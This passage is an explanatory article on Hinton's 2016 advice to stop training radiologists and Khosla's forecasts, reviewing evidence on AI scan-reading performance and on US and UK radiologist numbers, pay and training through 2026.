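# Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists and what happened next

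## What exactly did Hinton and Khosla predict?

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped develop neural networks, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. In October 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla had predicted more broadly in 2012 that software would take over most of what the average doctor does. People still cite both predictions in debates about which jobs AI will replace, and sometimes misquote them.

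### The remark in Toronto

Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016 at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a conference held by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. About 600 delegates came, including technology executives, investors and a Canadian government minister, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). Hinton was by then an emeritus professor who split his time between the university and Google. He and two other pioneers of machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, received a standing ovation and an award. The three also sat on a panel about the research frontier with Hinton's former student Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

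On the video of the panel, Hinton compares radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he says. He calls it "just completely obvious" that deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, because it will get "a lot more experience". He then hedges: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI forecasting, also transcribes this hedge. He finishes by saying that he had said this at a hospital, where it did not go down too well.

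Nobody on the stage objected. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers no pushback and admits that he found the argument compelling at the time. *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, in The Decoder, points out that Sutton can be seen nodding.

### Why radiology looked exposed

A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images, reports on them and advises the doctors who ordered them. Some also perform procedures such as biopsies, using live images to guide the needle. Hinton was not talking about radiologic technologists, who usually operate the scanners and are not physicians. Reading a scan, or examining the image and stating what it shows, is the part of a radiologist's job most like what neural networks had just learned to do.

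Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, so that they learn patterns without hand-written rules. Older mammogram software relied on features that engineers had chosen in advance, such as the shape or margin of a lump. A deep-learning system learns which features matter during training. *Deep learning in breast imaging*, a review of the field, gives this as the reason the newer programs outperform the older ones, provided there is enough data. The technique first drew wide attention in 2012, when AlexNet, a network that Hinton built with two of his students, won a major image-recognition contest by a large margin. The contest used ordinary photographs, but chest X-rays are also images, and hospitals already had large archives of them with radiologists' reports attached.

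The advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only because the training takes so long. In the United States, a future radiologist finishes college, spends four years in medical school and then enters residency, a period of paid specialist training that usually consists of one year of general clinical work and four of radiology. A student who started medical school in the autumn of 2016, when Hinton gave his talk, would have finished residency in mid-2025. A second-year resident who wrote about the prediction for The New Republic in 2024 had been in the third year of college when Hinton spoke. If software was going to overtake radiologists by 2021, or even 2026, a student choosing the field in 2016 was preparing for a job that might not last much longer than the training.

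### What the remark claims

Hinton's forecast about software, or the capability claim, was that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, which means by October 2021 or October 2026. Whether software met those deadlines depends partly on what "do better" means. Hinton did not specify a type of scan, a test, or whether the software had to beat an average radiologist or the best one. A lenient reader might accept a program that outscores radiologists at spotting one disease in a set of stored images, while a strict reader would want it to handle all the images a radiologist reads in a day.

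Hinton argued that a network could gain more experience than a radiologist, who can look at only so many scans in a career, because it can train on as many as anyone can collect and label. This is a good argument for common conditions but a weaker one for rare ones. Hinton himself said that day that deep learning helps with any problem that needs prediction as long as there is a lot of data, according to Synced's *Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary* (2017). The radiologist Curtis Langlotz later pressed the point about rare conditions in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019), citing a catalogue with nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations and noting that radiologists learn to detect the uncommon diseases too.

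The training advice does not follow from the capability claim alone. Software could read scans better than people do and still need a physician to sign off on every result because regulators or hospitals require it. Even if the software could work unsupervised, radiologists might still be needed if the rest of their job kept them busy or doctors ordered many more scans. Hinton addressed none of this in the video. His remark that there were already plenty of radiologists covers only the possibility that the software might arrive late, in which case the existing workforce would fill the gap. Gans similarly thinks the prediction about diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise, while the training advice depended on many things outside it.

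Hinton's coyote comparison implies that radiologists' jobs are doomed, but it includes no number or date. In Synced's summary, written by an attendee, Hinton tells students to avoid radiology because the jobs would be gone within five years. In the video, his five-year prediction is about the software's performance, not employment. He may have put it more strongly on other occasions, since the same summary describes the line as a joke he often made.

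Whether or not he was joking, Hinton repeated the prediction for publication when the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee interviewed him for The New Yorker. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him in nearly the same words, including the coyote, now called Wile E. Coyote, the "completely obvious" five years and the fallback of ten. This makes the Toronto version hard to dismiss as an offhand remark.

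### Khosla's Doctor Algorithm

Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and now runs the investment firm Khosla Ventures, which has invested in many digital health companies, so he had a stake in the future he described. In Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*, he said that he tore a knee ligament while skiing just before Christmas, took his MRI scan to three doctors and got three different recommendations. He had already been thinking about India, where he saw no way to train enough doctors, however much money was available.

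The news site TechCrunch ran Khosla's essay *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* in January 2012. Khosla argues that most visits to a doctor end in a routine diagnosis and a standard treatment, which software could handle at least as well as the median physician. He says no doctor can remember all of a patient's test results or keep up with all the research, but a computer can. He calls the software "Doctor Algorithm", or "Dr. A", and expects people to mock its early versions.

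In his essay, Khosla set out a looser, more tentative timetable than Hinton's. He predicted that software would offer a useful second opinion in three years, or maybe seven (2015 or 2019). In five or ten years (by 2017 or 2022), it would become what he calls "bionic software", which amplifies a physician's own understanding. Within 10 to 15 years (2022 to 2027), he expected to be able to ask his phone for an opinion "far more accurate" than the one he got from the average physician in 2012. He made this last step conditional on continued investment and on keeping the American Medical Association, the doctors' main professional body, from blocking it politically.

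Khosla gave no date for his boldest prediction: "Eventually, we won't need the average doctor". He still thought software would need the top 10 or 20% of doctors for at least two more decades to improve at diagnosis, while less brilliant doctors would help with empathy, advice and bedside manner. His essay is about doctors in general and never mentions radiologists, so what happened in radiology is only one piece of evidence for or against his prediction.

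### Where the 80 percent comes from

Most people who remember Khosla's forecast remember the figure of 80 percent, which comes mainly from a talk he gave later that year. On 28 August 2012, Thomas Goetz of Wired interviewed him on stage at the Health Innovation Summit in San Francisco, as HIT Consultant (2012) reported. Davis Liu, a family doctor in the audience, wrote in *Vinod Khosla* that Khosla said machines could replace 80 percent of doctors, and that making the right diagnosis was a far simpler problem than building a driverless car. According to Liu, Khosla then challenged any doctor present to rebut him, and no one responded.

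Liu wondered where the 80 percent came from. The answer may be in his own notes, which record Khosla's reasoning that a machine would need to perform at the 80th percentile of doctors, and so be better than four doctors in five. If so, the figure is a cut-off on a ranking, not an estimate of how much medical work software can do, let alone how many doctors a health system could spare. The cardiologist Eric Topol agreed with Khosla that technology would transform medicine, but in an email that HIT Consultant reprinted, he rejected the further claim that it would replace 80 percent of the workforce.

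By December, Khosla was applying the percentage to doctors' tasks instead. In his Fortune essay *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, he wrote that computers would "eventually" replace 80% of what doctors do and amplify their abilities. He added that "we'll need fewer doctors" but didn't say how many fewer.

The two essays have since been confused with each other. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vinod Khosla*, an entry in an online list of failed AI predictions, attributes the sentence "Eighty percent of what doctors do will be replaced by technology" to the TechCrunch essay, gives the deadline as "within the next decade", and marks the prediction as wrong in 2022. The sentence does not appear in the version of the essay that Khosla's firm republished. The closest match is in the Fortune essay, which sets no deadline for the 80 percent. *Vinod Khosla bets big on big data* (Lev-Ram,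 2013) likewise reported that the claim about doctors would come true "someday". Khosla did set dates for other predictions, which concerned the quality of a machine's opinion.

Khosla tried to correct the record, but not always consistently. "I'm not saying humans have no role," he said in MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014). In a long paper from September 2016, excerpted on an O'Reilly page, he changed the 80 percent to a share of the time that doctors spend on medicine and denied that it meant 80 percent of physicians. Fortune's *How Virtual Doctor Visits Could Rehumanize Health Care* (2016) reports that a few weeks later, in the same month as Hinton's remark, he angrily rebuked a fellow investor, Marc Andreessen, for saying that Khosla believed doctors would "go away". Yet in 2017 he told Xconomy that there was "no reason an oncologist should be a human being".

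### Others who said the same, and three who did not

Others made similar forecasts in 2016. Langlotz, who dates the peak of the hype to that year, lists several. In June Andrew Ng, the founder of Google's deep-learning project, told The Economist that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants. In late September Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist who helped design the US health-insurance reform of 2010, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists". The trade publication AuntMinnie ran an article titled *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016). Two weeks before Hinton spoke, Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the Harvard Business Review that much professional work is routine once broken into parts.

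These forecasts, none of them made by a radiologist, differ in strength. Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote about work, which could shrink without anyone losing a job, whereas Ng's comparison was about the people who do it. Ng raised the subject again in November 2017, asking whether radiologists should worry about their jobs now that AI could diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* pointed out that radiologists also decide which images to take, confer on difficult diagnoses and discuss treatment with patients. Contrary to Hinton's advice, it told anyone training in the field that it was "probably safe to carry on".

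A more careful dissent came from the conference's own hosts. Ajay Agrawal, the founder of Creative Destruction Lab, had told the delegates in 2016 that AI would make prediction cheap, so that jobs built on prediction would decline and jobs built on judgment would grow. He then wrote the book *Prediction Machines* (2018) with Gans and a third Toronto economist, Avi Goldfarb, and they used part of it to examine what Hinton had said. They found five roles in medical imaging that would remain for humans, at least in the short and medium term:

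- choosing which image to take
- using live images during medical procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overriding the machine's recommendation, perhaps because of information it lacks

Gans has since gloated about this passage, in which the three economists identified the weak step in Hinton's reasoning before the deadlines arrived. But they left open whether the profession would flourish, which they said depended on whether radiologists were the best people to fill the five roles. They wrote that other specialists might take over those roles, or that a new job might emerge that combined radiology with pathology.

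## Has AI become better than radiologists at reading scans?

By October 2021, Hinton's first deadline, software had beaten radiologists on some narrow tests but had not shown the same advantage in hospitals. By October 2026, one program could outscore most radiologists across a wide range of abdominal findings. Software had also improved breast screening in a large trial, though a radiologist still read every image.

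Two numbers measure how well a person or program reads scans. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 have the disease. A reader who flags 80 of those 100, and 90 of the 900 healthy people, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same reader would flag 8 of them along with 99 healthy people. Screening therefore needs very high specificity, because few of the people screened have the disease.

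A reader can always raise one number by letting the other fall, for instance by flagging everybody. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader scores a random scan with the disease higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

### Computer-aided detection

Before deep learning arrived, software had already disappointed breast radiologists once. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early trials went well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the technology in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare began paying for it in 2001. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

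The software performed poorly in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. The seven clinics that adopted the software did about 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter blames the extra biopsies on doctors' fear of missing a cancer. Once the computer has marked a spot, a doctor will probably recommend a biopsy, even if she would have judged the spot harmless on her own. That explains the biopsies, but not why the clinics found no extra cancers. A 2004 experiment that Mousa describes may help explain this. Twenty breast-screening specialists read a set of films with the computer's marks and found barely half of the cancers, while a second group read the same films without the marks and found 68%. The gap was largest where the software had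 missed the cancer, and many of the specialists seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer.

### CheXNet and the 2021 deadline

CheXNet, the program that prompted Andrew Ng's 2017 question about radiologists' jobs, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. On the most lenient reading of Hinton's claim, software had therefore met his deadline about a year after he set it. Several companies followed with programs that beat radiologists on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with known answers.

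Most of these programs look for one finding in one type of image. Wachter describes how Miriam Bredella, a New York bone radiologist, watched a demonstration of software for arm fractures. It found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other. The company's representative admitted that the software had not been trained to find the second break. A hospital can buy many such programs, but Mousa points out that about 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans Americans have.

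The images that developers use are also easier than the ones radiologists face. A typical training set includes only scans with a clear diagnosis, often one that two or three experts agree on, and leaves out images that are blurred, dark or taken at an odd angle. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they make. Hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently, and a program's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Even so, 38% of the models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites in 2024 had been tested on data from only one hospital.

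Benchmarks can also be a poor measure of radiologists' accuracy. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, contains a similar warning about comparing radiologists with software. One deep-learning program, working alone, beat 61% of 101 radiologists on test sets from earlier studies. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings from real screening programmes, the two did about equally well.

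In October 2021, software could beat radiologists in tests on one disease using stored images, but it could not take over the variety of scans that a radiologist reads in a day.

### Breast screening after 2021

The best evidence from real patient care comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to traditional screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and half to screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

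In the trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports these figures in a review of the trial's three main analyses. Studies without random assignment have found smaller gains in detection, of 17% and 18%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the use of AI in live screening in Germany's national programme.

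The Swedish researchers also checked whether the software, while raising the detection rate, led radiologists to overlook other cancers. They did this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

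This is a strong result for software that assists radiologists. For most women in the AI group, a program in effect replaced the second radiologist, and the screening improved. But the trial does not show how well the program would have done alone.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Norwegian researchers compared two versions of a model on stored mammograms from a screening programme. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening and to 44.5% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught. However, the older version had done as well on the interval cancers, and several competing programs have reached nearly the same AUC of about 0.93. The researchers suspect that software reading mammograms alone may have stopped improving.

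### One program for many findings

On 18 September 2026, a month before Hinton's later deadline, Alibaba's research arm DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital described a program called RADAR in the journal Science. It reads CT scans of the abdomen taken with contrast dye and looks for 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures. This greatly reduces the need for a separate program for each disease.

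The developers trained RADAR on more than 400,000 scans and radiologists' reports on them, according to their own summary, *RADAR*. Earlier programs usually needed doctors to label the images by hand. RADAR instead locates each organ and then links that part of the scan to the matching part of the report, so that a small abnormality is not missed among the large amount of normal tissue.

The developers compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 of them senior and 15 junior, on scans of 300 patients. RADAR's average performance beat 23 of the 26, and the three who did slightly better were all senior, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). When the radiologists worked with RADAR's prompts, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. These results come from a test set, and the article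 notes that doctors in practice also consider the patient's symptoms, medical history and laboratory results.

Another program also outscored radiologists on a second test set. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* compared it with four radiologists on 229 CT scans of the chest and abdomen. For 16 findings, the program's AUC was 0.88, while the radiologists' ranged from 0.78 to 0.81. The program still made 423 errors, and its evaluators classed about 5% of them as clinically significant.

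A radiologist reading a scan has to spot any abnormality and also say what it probably is. In *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR on the second step with 517 liver tumour patients from a Beijing hospital. They counted the highest-scoring of four diagnoses as RADAR's answer, which was right in 54.4% of cases. RADAR labelled 31% of the malignant tumours as hemangioma, a benign growth.

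The test used RADAR in a way its developers had not trained it for. RADAR decides separately whether each finding is present, so its scores for different diagnoses are not meant to be compared. When Yamagishi and colleagues left the program unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of the liver, accuracy rose to 79.9% and the share of malignant tumours labelled benign fell to 1%. The classifier also had scans from four stages of the contrast dye's passage instead of one, but the gain was similar with a single stage. RADAR had evidently learned much of what it needed to tell the tumours apart, but its standard output did not make good use of it. No radiologists read the same cases, so we don't know how either version compares with them.

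### General-purpose models

Patients and doctors now also upload scans to general-purpose chatbots. In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India introduced Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of 50 hard cases, to test these models against radiologists (Datta et al., 2025). Board-certified radiologists got 83% of the cases right, radiologists in training 45%, and the best model about 30%. Two months later, the same group announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51%, higher than the trainees (CRASH Lab, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025).

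The second version of the exam, from 2026, has 200 cases and a different scoring system. A reader states a diagnosis and a level of confidence, gains points for being right and loses as many for being wrong with the same confidence. Answering "I don't know" loses no points. The panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists, so confident wrong answers accounted for much of the gap in scores.

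The RadLE cases are deliberately hard, and even the radiologists earned less than half of the points. The exam is weak evidence of how the models would handle routine chest X-rays, but it does show how fast they are improving. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models by October.

Other tests suggest that the models can read scans in odd ways that their scores don't show. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven frontier systems 32 real cases, each with a feature chosen to trip up simple pattern matching. They concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists make this mistake too, but *ClinEdge* graded the models against each patient's actual clinical course, so it doesn't measure who makes it more often. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that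 a model can sometimes answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray. In that study, the majority answer of three human readers was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of three freely downloadable models.

Specialised training still helps a great deal, so a poor result from a chatbot is weak evidence about what the best medical software can do. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) reports that Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies, beat the leading general-purpose models at diagnosing and describing abnormalities. This comparison between programs doesn't show how Neuro-VL would compare with a specialist in brain imaging. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside radiology. A 2015 network design that the dermatologist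 Magnus Lynch had adapted to skin images correctly diagnosed 62% of 200 skin lesions, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each diagnosed 42% correctly.

### What software may do alone

These scores don't authorize a program to work without a doctor. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine, but clearance usually permits a device only to assist a doctor. The FDA treats assistive software differently from autonomous software, which can issue a result that no physician has seen. A physician must review the output of assistive software before signing the report.

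The maker of an assistive program must show that the program performs as well as similar products already on the market. For an autonomous program, as Mousa described the rules in 2025, the maker must also prove that it will reject any scan that is blurred, comes from an unusual machine or falls outside its competence. The FDA asks for more because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Wachter adds that the agency's reviews usually cover one diagnosis at a time, and that each can take many months and cost more than $1 million. This system suits a program like RADAR poorly, because separate reviews of its 146 findings could cost more than $100 million.

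IDx-DR is one of the few programs allowed to work autonomously, but only under narrow conditions. It checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and the software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centred on a particular part of the retina. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the program must stop and refer the patient to an eye-care professional. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 diabetic patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Radiologists do not normally read these photographs, so the program did not take any work from them.

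Insurance is a further obstacle. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, according to Mousa, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign its reports could have to pay for the errors itself. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, promises to compensate clinics for the program's mistakes, provided they have followed the conditions on its label.

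Requiring a physician's signature makes sense only if the physician catches the software's errors, so a doctor who nearly always agrees with the software adds little protection. Langlotz, the radiologist who had questioned Hinton's argument, gives Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which software finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. He argues that the radiologist is still useful because she will spot some of the 5% that the software misses. That is plausible, since people and programs make different mistakes. But the old problem with computer-aided detection remains, and Sánchez cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion.

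### The verdict by task

Hinton was right about detecting a single common condition in stored images, and it happened sooner than he predicted. By 2017, software could beat radiologists at some tasks of this kind.

Software working alone is roughly as good as a radiologist at reading real screening mammograms. Software can also assist radiologists by marking suspicious areas and picking out the mammograms that need a second radiologist. Screening this way is at least as good as having two radiologists read every mammogram without software. This is the only one of these conclusions based on a large randomised trial in actual patient care.

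For abdominal CT scans, the best program now detects a wide range of findings better than most radiologists, at least on a test set and without the patient's history. This is the strongest evidence that AI met Hinton's ten-year deadline. The evidence that software can also name what it has found is much weaker.

In mid-2026, radiologists still outperformed general-purpose models on difficult cases from many types of scan, though their lead in accuracy was narrow. Nobody has yet shown that a program in a working hospital can read everything a radiologist reads in a day as well as the radiologist does. If Hinton meant that by "do better", his prediction had not come true by either deadline.

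## What happened to radiologists' jobs, and why?

The United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016. They earn more, and hospitals struggle to hire enough of them. The main reason is that doctors keep ordering more scans. AI has probably had little effect on radiologists' jobs or pay, because it does not yet seem to save most of them much time.

### The number of radiologists

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) counts physicians as active if they have finished training, hold a licence and work at least 20 hours a week. Physicians choose their own specialty category, and most radiologists choose one of three. The counts below come from the AAMC's *2014 Physician Specialty Data Book* (2014), a later edition (AAMC, 2018) and, for 2024, Becker's Physician Leadership's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*.

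| | 2013 | 2017 | 2024 | Change, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology and diagnostic radiology | 27,570 | 27,719 | 28,618 | +3% |
| Neuroradiology | 2,917 | 3,682 | 5,193 | +41% |
| Vascular and interventional radiology | 2,581 | 3,416 | 4,020 | +18% |
| All three | 33,068 | 34,817 | 37,831 | +9% |
| All physicians | 829,962 | 892,856 | 1,032,365 | +16% |

The total number of radiologists grew by about 1.3% a year up to 2017 and 1.2% a year afterwards, so the arrival of deep learning made no visible difference to the trend. The economist Christoph Herpfer gives a similar figure, about 10% over ten years, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the number of physicians grew nearly twice as fast, and the number of radiologists grew only slightly faster than the population, from 11.1 per 100,000 Americans in 2010 to 11.5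 in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026).

Over the longer period in the table, growth in the other two categories more than makes up for the first category's 2.4% decline between 2016 and 2021, a figure from the AAMC's *What's your specialty?*. The first row alone might suggest that Hinton was right.

Federal job statistics are too noisy to show whether the number of radiologist jobs has changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 jobs in May 2023, and its *Physicians and Surgeons* page gives 28,700 for 2025. The difference of about a tenth could be chance, because the 2023 estimate has a standard error of 5.2%.

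The 26% increase in radiologists sometimes mentioned in discussions of Hinton's prediction is a forecast for the next three decades, not an increase that has already happened. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, modelled how many radiologists would enter and leave the workforce. It projected a 25.7% rise, from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023 to 47,119 by 2055, if the number of residency places stayed the same. The rise would be 40.3% if places increased, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*, and 20.9% if radiologists kept leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic, according to the American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership*.

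The institute also expects Americans to have 16.9% to 26.9% more scans by 2055, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. Supply and demand would therefore grow at about the same pace, so the present shortage would persist. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports that some radiologists doubt anyone can forecast their workforce 30 years ahead.

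Another mistake is to count a shortage of radiologic technologists as a shortage of radiologists. Technologists operate the scanners, which software that reads scans does not do. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, discusses the prediction alongside a shortfall of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Pay and vacancies

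Headcount is a weak measure of demand for radiologists because it depends mainly on how many people enter training and how many retire. Pay and vacancies react to demand much sooner. The federal government has funded roughly the same number of residency places across all specialties for 30 years, according to the ACR Bulletin. Radiology programmes did expand by about a third between 2010 and 2025, but a new place takes at least five years to produce a radiologist. If demand doubled, headcount would hardly move for years, and after a collapse in demand, most of today's radiologists would still be counted until they retired or found other work.

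Radiologists' average pay in 2025 was $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the survey. The lower figure, which Mousa cites, is 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. The number of radiologists also grew, which would normally push pay down, so demand must have grown faster than supply.

The official median is lower, at $420,860 in May 2025. Very high earners pull up an average but not a median. The government's survey also seems to include some residents, since a tenth of the radiologists in the 2023 round earned less than $79,760.

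In May 2026 the recruitment platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The count may overstate demand, because recruiters have an interest in making the market look busy and employers can advertise the same job twice. But the market has clearly changed since early 2015, when the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the country had too many radiologists. By August 2016 radiology was among a large recruitment firm's 20 most requested specialties for the first time since 2012, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Is Radiology Part of the Physician Shortage?* (2016). When Hinton said two months later that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", the surplus had begun to disappear.

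The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's prediction. That is several times the profession's national growth rate, so it mostly reflects the growth of one very successful hospital group.

### The shortage in Britain

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is also short of radiologists, although it has been adding them about three times as fast as the United States. The number of consultants (fully trained specialists) grew by an average of 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had replies from every department. The number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year over the same period. The college calculates that the NHS has 32% fewer consultants than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, and expects the shortfall to reach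 40% by 2030.

The college campaigns for more radiologists, and its shortfall figure is based on what it estimates safe care requires, not on the number of jobs on offer. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share of the year before. Hospitals' spending to get their scans read anyway is stronger evidence. They paid £362 million for outside companies, temporary doctors and extra shifts by their own staff, enough to cover the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants.

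### Did the prediction put students off?

American students may have been a little less keen on radiology in the years after 2016, but the effect was small and did not last. Each March, a national system called the Match assigns medical graduates to residency programmes. In 2018 there were 55 diagnostic radiology places for every 100 applicants, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. By 2020 there were 64, which implies about a tenth fewer applicants. Even then, only 35 of 1,146 places went unfilled.

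Applications may have fallen because Hinton and others scared students away. A simpler explanation is that students had heard about the poor job market of the mid-2010s. Application numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Applications then recovered strongly. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2023 every place was filled and only 67.2% of applicants got one. The number of applicants has since dropped by 15.5%. Renewed worry about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 may be one reason, but the competition could also have put off weaker candidates. In the latest cycle, the number of radiology applicants fell by 3.8%, while applications to all specialties fell by 6%.

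The interventional radiologist Tonie Reincke told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries talk of AI may discourage students and worsen the shortage. So far it has not left programmes short of trainees. They offered a record 1,208 first- and second-year places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98% of the 2026 places, based on figures in AuntMinnie (2026). Including interventional radiology, the total for 2026 was 1,478, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). In Britain, competition for training posts rose from about four applicants per post in 2013 to 11 in 2025.

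### If training had stopped in 2016

If American programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting residents after October 2016, but let existing ones finish, the first missing class would have entered in 2017 and qualified in 2022. By late 2026, five classes of radiologists would be missing.

Programmes filled 4,421 diagnostic radiology places from 2018 to 2021, according to APDR's figures. If the 2017 class was about the same size as the 2018 class, roughly 5,500 radiologists entered training over those five years, or one in seven of those now practising. If programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the workforce would be missing those radiologists, and about 6,000 more who entered between 2022 and 2026 would be missing from training.

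This is a rough estimate. Some residents drop out, and many who finish do a fellowship of a year or more before taking a permanent job, which lowers the true number. But the estimate also leaves out the separate interventional programmes, which would raise it. Either way, the country would have lost several thousand radiologists when hospitals already could not find enough.

### Why demand for scans grew

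The ageing of the American and British populations explains only a small part of the growth, even though older people need more scans. The Neiman Institute forecasts that imaging will grow by 16.9% to 26.9% by 2055, or less than 1% a year, if the population grows and ages but imaging rates stay as they are. But American radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3% a year.

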